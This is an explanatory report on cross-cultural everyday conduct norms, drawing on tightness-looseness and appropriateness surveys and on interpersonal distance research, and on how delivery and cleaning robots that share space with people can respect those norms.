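# Everyday conduct norms across cultures and the robots that must follow them

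## What are everyday conduct norms, and why do they matter for robots?

Everyday conduct norms are the informal rules people in a place share about how to behave in ordinary situations, such as how loudly to talk in a library, which side of a corridor to walk on, and whether to eat on a bus. Hardly anyone writes them down, and most people follow them without noticing. They have become a problem for engineers because robots now deliver meals, mop floors and carry goods among people who expect these rules to be followed, and because the rules vary from place to place.

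Suppose a knee-high delivery robot rolls into a pharmacy to collect a prescription for a customer at home. A man at the counter is talking quietly to the pharmacist, and a woman stands at least two meters behind him. An older man sits by the wall, someone is reading the label on a bottle of cough syrup, and a customer with a walking frame is heading for the exit. The robot has to work out where the line ends. The woman is probably next and keeping back so as not to overhear, but the seated man may have a place after her, and the person reading the label may or may not be waiting. The robot also has to decide how close to stop behind the last person, whether to back out of the aisle to let the walking frame through, and whether to speak. A recorded "order for collection" would tell the pharmacist why it was there, but it would also break the quiet, and if it included a name, everyone in the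 shop would learn whose medicine the robot had come for.

A robot that only avoided collisions could drive through the two-meter gap and straight up to the counter. It would touch no one and break no law, but everyone in the room would see it as cutting in line.

### What counts as an everyday norm

An everyday norm is an informal, widely shared rule about what is appropriate in an ordinary situation. The large surveys of norms cover situated behaviors, each of which is one behavior in one situation, such as eating on a bus. The situation is specified because few behaviors are appropriate everywhere or rude everywhere. For example, singing is appropriate at a birthday party but not in a bank.

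Laws, unlike everyday norms, have a text and officials who enforce it, but they can still be of limited help to a robot. In England, the Highways Act of 1835 bans "carriages" from sidewalks, and it is unclear whether a delivery robot is a carriage. *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* (Warnes, 2026) cites Tanya Braun, a director at the pedestrian charity Living Streets, who says ministers tend to call this "a legal grey area" when asked. The article also reports that companies in Philadelphia persuaded the authorities to classify delivery robots as "pedestrians", with rights similar to those of people on foot. Neither a clear ban on carriages nor pedestrian status would settle whether a robot should wait for a stroller where the sidewalk narrows.

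A person can waive their own preference, but the order of a line belongs to everyone in it. The woman in the pharmacy can therefore let the robot go ahead of her, but not ahead of the man on the chair.

Safety rules, such as a speed limit or a minimum braking distance, exist to prevent injury, and they apply whether or not anyone nearby knows about them. Norms are often stricter. Personal space, the area around a person that others should stay out of, usually extends well past the point where contact becomes likely. A robot that stops a hand's width behind someone's calves can therefore be safe and still be much too close.

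### What people do, what they approve of and how they react

A descriptive norm is what most people in a place do, and an injunctive norm is what most people there approve or disapprove of. The two usually coincide, but along a busy road most cyclists may ride on the sidewalk while most residents, including some of the cyclists, disapprove of it. A robot that learns by counting what people do on camera learns the descriptive norm, and if it copied the cyclists, it would annoy most residents.

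Some norms mainly keep people out of each other's way. Passing on the left is a coordination convention, a rule that works because everyone follows the same one, and passing on the right would work just as well if everyone did it. People are rarely tempted to break such a convention, whereas keeping a library quiet requires them to hold back remarks they would like to make. A robot programmed to pass on the wrong side will keep moving to the same side as oncoming pedestrians, even if none of them thinks it rude.

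When somebody breaks a norm, others may respond with a sanction, which is anything that penalizes the violation, from a look to a confrontation. A customer who walks past a line to the counter may get a stare and, if that fails, an "excuse me, we're waiting". A stare is often enough among people, but it has much less effect on a machine. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) analyzed video of cleaning robots at a large European airport. In one clip, travelers outside a restroom stare at a robot that has stopped in front of the door, with no effect on its movement.

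Some places do more of this sanctioning than others. Tight cultures have strong norms and tolerate little deviance, while loose cultures have weak norms and tolerate more. If a passenger unwraps a hot sandwich on a commuter train in a tight culture, several people look up and one of them may say something. In a loose culture the others keep reading, though quite a few might agree, if asked, that it is slightly bad manners. So two places can have the same rule but enforce it more or less strictly, and a robot that breaks it would meet more disapproval in one than in the other.

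### Where robots and people share space in 2026

Most figures on deployment come from companies and trade bodies. Warnes reports that Starship Technologies, the leading operator of sidewalk delivery robots, said in November 2026 that it works in 27 locations across eight countries and has completed more than 11 million trips. In June it was leaving more than 60 college campuses and moving 1,200 robots to cities, according to King's *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (2026). In England, Living Streets counted seven towns and cities with delivery robots in October, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026), and the food delivery company Deliveroo was about to start in London's Canary Wharf with robots from the US firm Coco. The Department for Transport had told Parliament in July that existing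 robots operate in partnership with local authorities and that a new bill would provide for trials. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, reported sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500 of them, but that category includes robots that move materials as well as those that make deliveries, so the figure doesn't show how many robots use sidewalks. Hospitality robots came second and cleaning robots third. Suppliers also sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids, which are robots over 140 centimeters tall that resemble people. The federation notes that most humanoid applications remain specialized and often need a human operator. It bases all these sales figures on a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry.

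### From a model's output to a moving robot

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a physical or simulated body. A delivery robot is an embodied agent, and so is a figure that a model steers through a virtual apartment, but a chatbot that answers questions about etiquette is not. Roboticists sometimes use the term more broadly. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) also counts people as embodied agents, and defines navigation as an embodied agent changing its position to reach a goal.

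A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Engineers often use one to plan a robot's actions, and other software has to turn the plan into movement. In the pharmacy, the robot's computer might send the model a camera image, the errand, and a list of things the robot can do, such as driving to a point, waiting or playing a message. The model might return "wait behind the woman in the green coat." A second program then locates the woman in the image, works out where she is on the robot's map and selects a point behind her. A path planner computes a route to that point, and a motion controller converts the route into speed and steering commands many times a second. A separate obstacle detector can stop the wheels if something comes too close.

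There are several ways to build the lower layers. Singamaneni and colleagues, who classified 193 articles on the subject, distinguish software that chooses a path across the whole map from software that generates motion from moment to moment. Some systems of the second kind simulate possible trajectories and pick one. Others treat people and objects as if they exerted forces on the robot, and others learn from data which command to issue for a given sensor reading. Many robots navigate with these methods and no language model, and some newer models produce motor commands directly instead of text.

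Any of these layers can cause a breach of manners. The model may misjudge where the line ends. Or it may judge this correctly, but a path planner that represents people only as obstacles may send the robot between the woman and the counter because that route is the shortest. A robot could therefore cut in line even if its model answers every written question about waiting in line correctly.

### What a body changes

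A user can ignore a chatbot's sentence that breaks a norm, but a robot takes up floor space, so even standing still is a way of behaving. Brown and colleagues recorded six hours of video of two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, and analyzed 40 episodes in depth. In one episode, a robot halts directly in the path of two pairs of passengers, who also stop because they cannot tell whether it is yielding or stuck. After a few seconds they start to walk around it, but the robot sets off again, into the new path of a mother and child, and the mother has to pull the child along to get past. The researchers call this the halting problem.

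Elsewhere in the footage, a robot heads for the gap between the first and second people waiting at a café. They step apart to make room, but the robot stops there, wiggles, and then goes around the far side, where a third person has to move. Outside the restroom, it drives between a couple and the bags at their feet. People recognize at a glance that bags belong to someone, or that three strangers facing a counter are a line, but the robots treated these areas as floor to clean. The problem is worse when there are several robots. The video in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), which a runner shot in September, shows several delivery robots blocking the way at once.

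Brown and colleagues argue that avoiding collisions is not enough, though they acknowledge that the airport robots mostly did so, caused only short delays and saved the cleaning staff time. A robot that brakes for no visible reason gets in people's way, and small frustrations add up as robots become more common. The cleaners also had to drive the machines away when they got stuck, so some of what looked like the robots' competence was the cleaners' work. The argument seems right, but the footage cannot establish how common such problems are, because the researchers chose clips to illustrate their points and took them all from one airport. Also, nobody had designed these robots to handle social situations.

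A robot's mistakes are also corrected late, because nobody reviews each movement beforehand the way a person can read a chatbot's draft before sending it. On October 26, 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a crosswalk against a red light. According to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), a bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR that the robot left before the police arrived. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, Starship, the operator, disputed this, saying the robot had moved to a safe spot by the road and stayed there for several minutes. The company attributed the misread signal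 to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the signals lined up, and it routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. Crossing on red breaks a law as well as an everyday norm, but a breach of manners would also be corrected only after the robot had moved.

Delivery robots also affect pedestrians who, unlike the customers, never chose to deal with them. Some pedestrians help the robots anyway. Brown and colleagues cite earlier fieldwork from Tallinn in which passers-by freed robots that were stuck in snow. Other encounters go badly. Warnes recounts a collision in England between a Starship robot and Emily Green, an 18-year-old wheelchair user. The two sides describe it differently. The company said she moved into the robot's path, and accused Living Streets of selectively editing the video. Green replied that dropped curbs are there for wheelchair users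 and that she cannot do without them. Whatever happened, most pedestrians would recognize the norm of leaving a dropped curb free for someone who needs it.

Polling suggests that many bystanders don't want the robots on sidewalks at all, although the figures come through Living Streets, a charity that campaigns for a ban. Business Matters reports that 60 percent of people in the UK opposed delivery robots on sidewalks in a YouGov poll, which the charity cited without a sample size or dates. The charity's campaign page, *My pavements are not for sale*, gives the figure as "half of Britons". Deliveroo's chief executive, Miki Kuusi, counters that the fears are theoretical and that the robots "blend in" on real streets.

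Whether robots follow everyday conduct norms depends partly on what they give up when their tasks conflict with other people's. Singamaneni and colleagues call a robot socially aware if it detects people and puts their safety first, keeps disturbance and confusion low, shows where it intends to go, and resolves conflicts in a social manner, if necessary at the expense of its own task. Most research has not addressed conflicts, because handling them requires some understanding of people's intentions, which are hard to predict.

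Giving way to others can prevent a robot from finishing its task, so a test has to score norm compliance and task completion separately. Norm compliance is the share of test cases in which an agent's actions respect the applicable norm, whether or not it finishes its task. A robot that drives straight to the pharmacy counter without waiting its turn and leaves with the medicine has completed its task but violated the norm. If it instead waits by the door and lets everyone else go first until the pharmacy closes, it has complied with the norm but failed to get the prescription.

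## How much do everyday norms differ between countries?

People in different countries largely agree about which everyday behaviors are acceptable in which situations. They differ more in how strict they are overall, and on a few points, such as singing at a funeral, they hold opposite views. Most of the evidence comes from two large surveys that asked people to rate behaviors in particular situations. The first, from the early 2000s, is best known for ranking nations by strictness, from "tight" to "loose". The second repeated most of the same questions in many more places twenty years later, and its researchers stressed how similar the answers were across countries.

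### Tight and loose nations

Gelfand, Raver and colleagues (2011), in *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. They counted the former East and West Germany separately, as well as Hong Kong and mainland China. Most samples had around 200 people, about half of them students, and came from one or a few cities.

The researchers scored tightness by asking participants how much they agreed with six statements about their country, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One was "People in this country almost always comply with social norms." Others concerned how clear the expectations are and whether people strongly disapprove of someone who acts inappropriately. People in some countries agree more readily with any survey statement, so the researchers subtracted each person's average answer across the whole survey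 from their ratings of the six statements. They then averaged the results for each nation and multiplied them by ten. A score of 10 means that people rated the six statements, on average, one point above their own average answer.

Pakistan scored highest, at 12.3, followed by Malaysia (11.8), India (11.0), Singapore (10.4) and South Korea (10.0). Ukraine scored lowest, at 1.6, below Estonia (2.6), Hungary (2.9), Israel (3.1) and the Netherlands (3.3). The United Kingdom (6.9) was close to the average of 6.5, and the United States (5.1) was somewhat looser. Some results contradict common stereotypes. Norway (9.5), for example, was tighter than Japan (8.6). The gap between Pakistan and Ukraine equals only slightly more than one point on the original six-point scale.

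The same participants rated how appropriate 12 behaviors were in each of 15 situations, for 180 ratings per person. The behaviors were arguing, bargaining, crying, cursing, eating, flirting, kissing, laughing out loud, listening to music on headphones, reading a newspaper, singing and talking. The situations included a funeral, a job interview, a library, a bus, a city sidewalk, a party and one's own bedroom. Gelfand and colleagues averaged each country's ratings to get its situational constraint, which is high where people consider few behaviors appropriate.

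The six statements record people's impressions of how strong norms are in general, while the 180 ratings record the injunctive norms themselves. Across the 33 nations, the correlation between the two measures was 0.55, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 that they have no linear relationship. Differences in tightness therefore account for about 30 percent of the variation in constraint. (One sentence in the article swaps "tight" and "loose" when reporting this result, but the supplement is correct.) An engineer can infer little from a country's tightness score alone about whether people there mind a conversation on a bus.

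Nationality accounted for 13 percent of the variation between individuals in answers about tightness and 31 percent of the variation in constraint. On both measures, most of the variation was between people from the same country.

Gelfand and colleagues explain tightness as a response to danger. A community that faces famine, floods, invasion or epidemics has to coordinate to survive, which is easier if everyone follows the same rules and is punished for breaking them. Governments, media and courts then restrict behavior as well, and people have less choice about how to act in everyday situations. They learn to watch themselves more closely, which helps keep the norms strong. To test the theory, the researchers correlated tightness with about 50 national indicators, after adjusting for gross national product per person. The table lists some of the threats.

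| Indicator | Correlation with tightness | Number of nations |
|---|---|---|
| Population density in 1500 | 0.77 | 11 |
| Prevalence of tuberculosis | 0.61 | 31 |
| Rural population density in 2000 | 0.59 | 30 |
| Food deprivation | 0.52 | 30 |
| Vulnerability to natural disasters | 0.47 | 30 |
| Territorial threats from neighbors, 1918–2001 | 0.41 | 27 |
| Historical prevalence of pathogens | 0.36 | 32 |
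| National population density in 2000 | 0.31 | 32 |

Tight nations also tended to have more autocratic governments (0.47), less open media (−0.53) and more people who attend religious services every week (0.54).

Most of the correlations are in the direction the theory predicts, and far more of them are statistically significant than chance would produce. But the strongest one is based on only 11 nations, and the one for national population density in 2000 is not significant at the usual threshold. The indicators also overlap, since countries that are short of food tend to have more disease. Neighboring countries share much of their history, so 33 nations provide less evidence than 33 unrelated cases would. Gelfand and colleagues acknowledge that the influences probably run in both directions. The theory is plausible, but a correlational study of this size cannot establish it.

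Tightness is distinct from both poverty and collectivism (strong ties to family and other in-groups). The tightness scores had almost no correlation with national wealth (0.05). A later review, *Culture's Constraints* (Gelfand, 2012), describes Japan as collectivist and tight but Brazil as collectivist and loose. Among individualist countries, it puts Germany on the tight side and the United States on the loose side.

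### The same questions in 90 societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, conducted between July 2023 and May 2024. The researchers kept the 12 behaviors from the earlier survey and added resting, shouting in anger and using a mobile phone. They also kept ten of the situations: a funeral, a library, a workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a public park, a city sidewalk, a bus, the movies and a party. Pairing each behavior with each situation gave 150 situated behaviors. Each participant rated a random selection of these on a six-point scale, which the researchers recoded to run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each situated behavior received about 5,560 ratings worldwide.

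The team registered its hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. The main results are based on answers from the 17,288 people in 71 societies who responded by the registered deadline. Results were similar in the full sample and in a smaller one that excluded participants who failed an attention check.

When people in one society rated a behavior in a given situation high or low, people in the other societies usually did too. In Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*, Eriksson gives the example of listening to music on headphones, which people all over the world consider inappropriate at a funeral but appropriate while walking down the street. He calls this consistency the most striking result and says one might have expected enormous cultural differences.

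To find out why the ratings are so similar, the researchers asked some participants what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of a given behavior. Participants could answer that the behavior was vulgar (coarse, filthy or indecent), inconsiderate (bad for other people) or senseless (of no benefit to the person doing it, or even harmful to them), that no one would disapprove, or that the problem was something else. They generally considered kissing in a job interview vulgar, laughing out loud in a library inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies senseless.

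The three concerns depend on the situation to very different degrees. Factors other than the behavior itself accounted for 9 percent of the variation in vulgarity, 60 percent in inconsiderateness, and 79 percent in lacking sense. For example, cursing is coarse almost anywhere, but a loud laugh mainly bothers people who are trying to read or listen.

People in very different societies also agreed on which concern applied. When Eriksson and colleagues split the societies into two halves by moral values, the correlations between the halves were 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense. The same behavior was also rated lower in situations where more people called it inconsiderate or senseless, with a correlation of −0.95. This result is less informative than the agreement between societies, because participants could answer that no one would disapprove, so the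 share who named a concern is partly a measure of disapproval itself.

### Individualistic morality and the remaining differences

Eriksson and colleagues explain much of the remaining variation between societies with a single dimension of values, which they call individualistic morality. This is the priority people give to protecting individuals (through care, fairness and liberty) over holding the group together (through loyalty, authority and purity). The distinction comes from Moral Foundations Theory, which traces moral judgments to a small set of intuitions.

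The researchers measured it with nine dilemmas that set the two kinds of concern against each other. In one, respondents judged what is right when someone must either cause a person pain or be disloyal to their kin. Societies' scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. High-scoring societies were also less religious and more accepting of homosexuality, abortion and divorce.

Societies with more individualistic morality gave higher ratings, and this dimension accounted for 57 percent of the variation in average ratings across the 71 societies. The relationship held after the researchers adjusted for income per person, and also after they accounted for similarities between neighboring societies and between those with related languages.

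People in more individualistic societies were relatively lenient about vulgar behavior but relatively strict about inconsiderate behavior, which fits a morality centered on harm to individuals. They were also stricter about behavior that lacks sense. That effect almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for how common each behavior was, so people in these societies may simply be more likely to see unusual behavior as wrong. These effects were all small compared with the difference in overall permissiveness.

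The researchers' model gives a rough estimate of that overall difference. A society's average rating rises by 0.28 points for each additional point of individualistic morality. Ethiopia and Sweden, at opposite ends of the moral scale, are 3.2 points apart, so the predicted gap between their average ratings is 3.2 × 0.28, or about 0.9 points. The uncertainty in the coefficient gives a range from about 0.7 to 1.1. The worldwide averages for situated behaviors run from about −2 for the least acceptable to about 2 for the most acceptable, so the 0.9-point gap is less than a quarter of that span.

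This comparison is only rough. The 0.9-point gap is between averages over all the situated behaviors, so two countries can be much further apart on particular ones, and differences in opposite directions cancel out. It also reflects just one cause of variation, and two real countries may differ by more or less than the model predicts. The four-point span depends on the choice of items and would be narrower if the survey left out shouting at funerals. It also combines differences between behaviors with differences between situations.

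Even so, the gap is big enough to support the researchers' conclusion that norms vary far more across situations than across societies. They add that someone who moves abroad will probably find much the same norms for mundane behavior as at home. Someone who moves to a less individualistic society may find the norms somewhat stricter, especially about vulgar behavior.

### What changed in twenty years

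Because the two surveys shared 12 behaviors and ten situations, Eriksson and colleagues could compare the old ratings with the new ones. Their main comparison covers 22 societies. The table shows how the average rating of each of nine of these behaviors changed, and in how many societies it rose.

| Behavior | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 22 of 22 |
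| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 21 of 22 |
| Eating | +0.28 | 19 of 22 |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 20 of 22 |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 13 of 22 |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 8 of 22 |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 9 of 22 |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 3 of 22 |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 4 of 22 |

Norms became only slightly more permissive overall, by 0.03 points on the six-point scale, although the study's title emphasizes this change. People mostly accepted and rejected the same behaviors in 2023 as in the early 2000s. However, ratings of several behaviors moved in the same direction almost everywhere. People tend to rate behaviors higher when they consider them common, so the spread of portable devices may explain the change for headphones, but the researchers did not test this.

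The researchers had predicted that inconsiderate behavior would become less acceptable over time and vulgar behavior more so, because economic development tends to make people care more about harm and less about purity. The first prediction was correct, but vulgar behavior also became less acceptable relative to other behaviors. They suggest that people may now see public vulgarity as harmful because it offends others, even if they disapprove of it less in private.

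The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it fits some behaviors better than others. They name flirting and cursing as vulgar behaviors that became less acceptable, but in their table the average rating of cursing rose slightly. With only 12 behaviors, the sharp drop for flirting could account for much of the effect. The comparison also covers just two points in time, so it can't show whether norms changed steadily or suddenly.

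In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States now and 50 years ago*, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) asked 555 Americans to rate how appropriate 37 behaviors were in the same 15 situations as a 1974 study. Most of the 14 behaviors that appeared in both studies had become somewhat less acceptable, with the largest drops for fighting and arguing.

The researchers also asked how loud and aggressive each behavior was and how much space it took up. Behaviors with more of these qualities had lower ratings in 2023, and their ratings had fallen more since 1974. The result on space is especially relevant to robots, which cannot avoid taking it up, although the participants were rating people. The comparison with 1974 is weak because it covers only 14 behaviors and the 1974 participants were all students.

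### Variation within countries and between settings

A single score for a country hides differences between settings. In *The cultural dimension of tightness–looseness*, Realo, Linnamägi and Gelfand (2015) examined the 2001 data from 200 Estonians and 276 Greeks in the 33-nation survey. Both countries were on the loose side, with tightness scores of 2.6 for Estonia and 3.9 for Greece. The analysis included three extra behaviors: blowing one's nose, belching and sleeping. The table gives the average rating of all 15 behaviors in eight of the 15 settings, on the original scale from 1 to 6.

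| Setting | Estonia | Greece | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 3.42 | 2.43 | 0.99 |
| Workplace | 3.75 | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| Classroom | 3.37 | 2.48 | 0.89 |
| Funeral | 2.63 | 2.05 | 0.58 |
| Bus | 3.88 | 3.49 | 0.39 |
| Restaurant | 3.75 | 3.39 | 0.36 |
| Doctor's office | 2.86 | 2.75 | 0.11 |
| City sidewalk | 4.12 | 4.07 | 0.05 |

Estonians and Greeks ranked the 15 settings in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Both allowed the least in a job interview and the most in one's own bedroom. But Greeks were significantly stricter in 13 of the 15 settings, and the difference ranged from almost nothing on the sidewalk to one point in the library. If people applied the same standards to machines, a robot moved from Tallinn to Athens could behave almost the same on the sidewalk but would need to be much more careful in a library.

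Realo and colleagues attribute the large differences at work and in class to hierarchy. In earlier research, Greeks scored higher than Estonians on power distance, the degree to which a culture emphasizes differences in rank, and they found arguing with a boss or a teacher far less acceptable than Estonians did. Hierarchy plausibly explains the difference over arguing, but not why the largest difference was in the library, where rank matters less. The samples also differed in their share of women, who made up 173 of the 200 Estonians.

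Estonians and Greeks both found crying appropriate at a funeral and laughing out loud inappropriate, but they disagreed about singing. Estonians rated it highly appropriate, while Greeks rated it one of the least appropriate things to do. The researchers note that Estonians still sing funeral songs in church and at the graveside, whereas Greek funeral laments have gradually disappeared. A robot could not have inferred this difference from the two countries' tightness scores or from a worldwide average.

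Gelfand writes in a 2012 review that every culture has some tight domains and some loose ones. She suggests that a domain may become tight because it is especially important in a country, as individual rights are in the United States.

Norms also vary within countries. *Tightness–looseness across the 50 united states* (Harrington and Gelfand, 2014) found that US states vary widely in how strongly people punish deviance and how much latitude they allow. *Where You Are Is Who You Are?* lists Mississippi, Alabama, Arkansas, Oklahoma and Tennessee as the tightest states in that study, and California, Oregon, Washington, Nevada, Maine and Massachusetts as the loosest. State and national scores come from different measures, so they cannot show whether Mississippi is tighter than, say, Portugal.

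*Historically rice-farming societies have tighter social norms in China and worldwide* describes a survey of 11,662 people in China. Norms were tighter in cities and in highly developed provinces such as Shanghai than in rural and remote areas, a pattern an American might not expect. Norms were also tighter in provinces with more disease, environmental disasters or wartime occupation, which is consistent with the theory that threats lead to tighter norms.

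Shanghai has tight norms even though it is a big, prosperous city. The consequences of tightness also seem to vary between countries. According to *Validation of the Chinese Cultural Tightness–Looseness Scale and General Tightness–Looseness Scale*, Chinese studies have found that people in tighter cultures report higher life satisfaction, but American research has linked tightness to lower happiness.

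The regional scores measure how strong norms are, and people within a country may still agree on which behaviors are worse. In the 2023 American study, average ratings of the 37 behaviors were almost identical for men and women, older and younger people, graduates and non-graduates, and liberals and conservatives, with correlations between these groups of 0.97 to 0.99. The study did not compare states.

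### Do the two findings conflict?

Cultures can be tight or loose even if norms are mostly the same everywhere, because countries can rank behaviors in the same order and still differ in how strict they are overall. Suppose people in one country rate the appropriateness of talking in a park at 5, eating on a bus at 4 and cursing in a library at 2, and people in another rate them at 4, 3 and 1. The order is the same in both countries, but the second is one point stricter about each behavior. Estonia and Greece come close to this pattern.

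The percentages are easy to misread for the same reason. Gelfand and colleagues averaged each person's 180 ratings before comparing nations, which removed the variation between situations, such as funerals and parties. Their figure of 31 percent is the share of the remaining differences between people that is associated with nationality. Eriksson and colleagues kept the variation between situations, and the differences between societies look small beside it. The same data can support both statements. Gelfand and colleagues collected the older ratings used in the comparison over time, and the behaviors rank in nearly the same order in those ratings as in the new ones.

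Tightness also includes how people react to a violation, which the ratings of behaviors do not measure. Eriksson and colleagues note that researchers still do not know how enforcement varies across everyday behaviors and situations, although cross-national data exist on sanctions in general.

The two surveys probably produce similar but not interchangeable rankings of how strict countries are. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that societies with individualistic morality and permissive norms can be regarded as looser. In their data, individualistic morality had a correlation of 0.90 with acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. In the earlier survey, tightness was less strongly related to such attitudes, with a correlation of −0.48 with how justifiable people found a list of behaviors that included those three. Participants in the 2025 survey also reported how tight their society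 was, which would allow a direct comparison, but the published analysis does not use those answers.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

Neither survey used representative samples. In the 2025 survey, the average age was 27 and at least 55 percent of participants were students. Their values correlated with those in representative surveys at 0.72 for attitudes to homosexuality, abortion and divorce, and at 0.81 for religious belief. In the 33-nation survey, the tightness scores of students and working adults correlated at 0.83. These checks are reassuring about broad differences in values and tightness, but nobody made a similar check for ratings of eating on a bus. The regional differences are another reason for caution, because the mainland Chinese participants in the 33-nation survey all came from Beijing.

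The figures for a particular behavior in a particular country are less reliable than the broad patterns. In the 2025 survey, a society's rating of a behavior in a given situation came from 54 people on average, and sometimes from only one. An engineer who programmed a robot to look up the right behavior in this data would sometimes be relying on the answers of a few students.

The scales also may not measure the same thing everywhere. A scale has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers whatever society they live in. The scale for individualistic morality had only partial invariance. Its nine dilemmas were related to each other in a similar way across societies, but people in some societies gave higher or lower answers to certain dilemmas for reasons unrelated to the attitude. The size of the difference between Ethiopia and Sweden is therefore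 uncertain, and Eriksson and colleagues advise caution about such comparisons. Answering habits could also distort the average ratings. If people in one country tend to choose higher numbers on any scale, the country will look more permissive than it is, although the order of its behaviors will stay the same. So the evidence that countries agree on the order is stronger than the evidence on how far apart they are.

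Ratings also measure what people consider appropriate, which can differ from what they do. Realo and colleagues sent psychology students to observe people in eight public settings in Tallinn and Athens, mostly in two 20-minute sessions each. In the six settings that the questionnaire also covered, people more often did what others had rated as more appropriate, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.86. But these correlations compare behaviors within a single country, and some behaviors, such as talking, are more common than others, such as belching, in every country. The correlations therefore do not show that differences in ratings between countries correspond to differences in behavior.

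The results for conduct were weaker, with significant differences in only two of the eight settings, the funeral and the city sidewalk. On the sidewalk, Greeks ate, smoked and read newspapers more, and Estonians talked and laughed more, even though the average ratings had been almost the same. On buses and in restaurants, the ratings differed but conduct did not differ noticeably. With so few sessions, the observers could easily have missed real differences. Still, a robot trained on camera footage from the two cities might have learned different norms from one trained on the questionnaires.

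The choice of questions probably makes countries look more alike than they are. For the first survey, researchers ran focus groups in each nation and kept only behaviors and situations that were relevant, translatable and unambiguous everywhere. This was necessary for a fair comparison, but it excludes customs that matter a lot in some places and little in others, such as taking off one's shoes at the door. Gelfand and colleagues also left nose-blowing out of their analysis, which turned out to be one of the behaviors on which Greeks and Estonians differed most in libraries, classrooms and workplaces. In the 2025 survey, local ethics rules kept questions about kissing out of the Saudi questionnaire and questions about both kissing and flirting out of the Kuwaiti one. Those omissions may have removed some of the largest differences.

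For robots, the most important gap is that most of the 15 behaviors are things only people do. A robot can talk, play music or block an aisle, but it does not eat, cry or flirt. The questions also don't cover how close to stand to a stranger, which side of a corridor to walk on, or how to tell where a line ends. Researchers have measured some of these separately, and the similarity of the ratings is no reason to expect similar results. Averaging across countries would make no sense for which side people pass on, because keeping left is correct in some places and wrong in others.

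## How do personal space and passing side differ, and how are they built into a robot?

The average distance people want to keep from a stranger during a conversation ranges from about 80 centimeters in Argentina to about 140 in Romania. Pedestrians tend to pass each other on the side their country drives on, keeping right in Germany and the United States and left in Japan and Singapore. Engineers often build both norms into a robot as numbers in a cost function, which a planner uses to compare possible paths. The numbers are easy to change, but there is little evidence about what they should be in a given place. A robot that keeps too much distance may be unable to move.

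### Hall's distance zones

The American anthropologist Edward Hall called the study of how people use space "proxemics". In *The Hidden Dimension* (1966), he divided the distance between two people into four zones. Intimate distance, up to about 46 centimeters, is for partners, family and very close friends, who can feel each other's body heat. Personal distance, from 46 to 122 centimeters, is for friends. Social distance, beyond that, is for more formal dealings. Public distance is farther still, and people at that range raise their voices and make little eye contact. Hall derived the figures mostly from middle-class adults in the northeastern United States, but roboticists apply them elsewhere too.

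Later authors disagree about where social distance ends. *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19* (Gokmen, Turen and colleagues, 2020) puts the limit at 12 feet, or about 3.7 meters. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) puts it at 2.1 meters, roughly where Hall separated the near part of the zone from the far part.

Hall expected the zones to vary between cultures, with people in "contact cultures" (southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries) standing closer and touching more than people in "noncontact cultures" (North America, northern Europe and Asia). Early studies often supported this, but many of them compared foreign and American students in the United States, and the foreign students may not have behaved as people do in their home countries. Later results were mixed, especially for Asia, and according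 to Sorokowska and colleagues, nobody had studied preferred distances in African countries.

### Preferred distances in 42 countries

In 2013, Sorokowska and colleagues surveyed 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. They recruited through advertisements, personal contacts and shopping malls because they wanted ordinary residents, not students. Each participant saw a drawing of two figures, A and B, at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 220 centimeters. Participants imagined being A and marked how close B could come before a conversation became uncomfortable. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person.

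People in Argentina, Peru, Bulgaria, Ukraine and Austria accepted the shortest distances from strangers, and people in Romania, Hungary, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Uganda wanted the longest (MinnPost, *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person*, 2017). Jarrett's *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world* (2017) puts the distance at about 80 centimeters in Argentina and 140 in Romania, with England near the middle at about one meter.

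Argentina and Peru fit Hall's theory, but Saudi Arabia and Austria rank at the opposite ends from those it predicts. Neighboring countries can also rank far apart, as Romania does from Bulgaria and Ukraine. Tightness doesn't predict distance any better. Hungary and Ukraine were both among the five loosest nations in the 33-nation survey, but Hungarians wanted strangers to stay far away and Ukrainians let them come close. The exact order is somewhat uncertain, because the Romanian average comes from only 56 people, 48 of them women.

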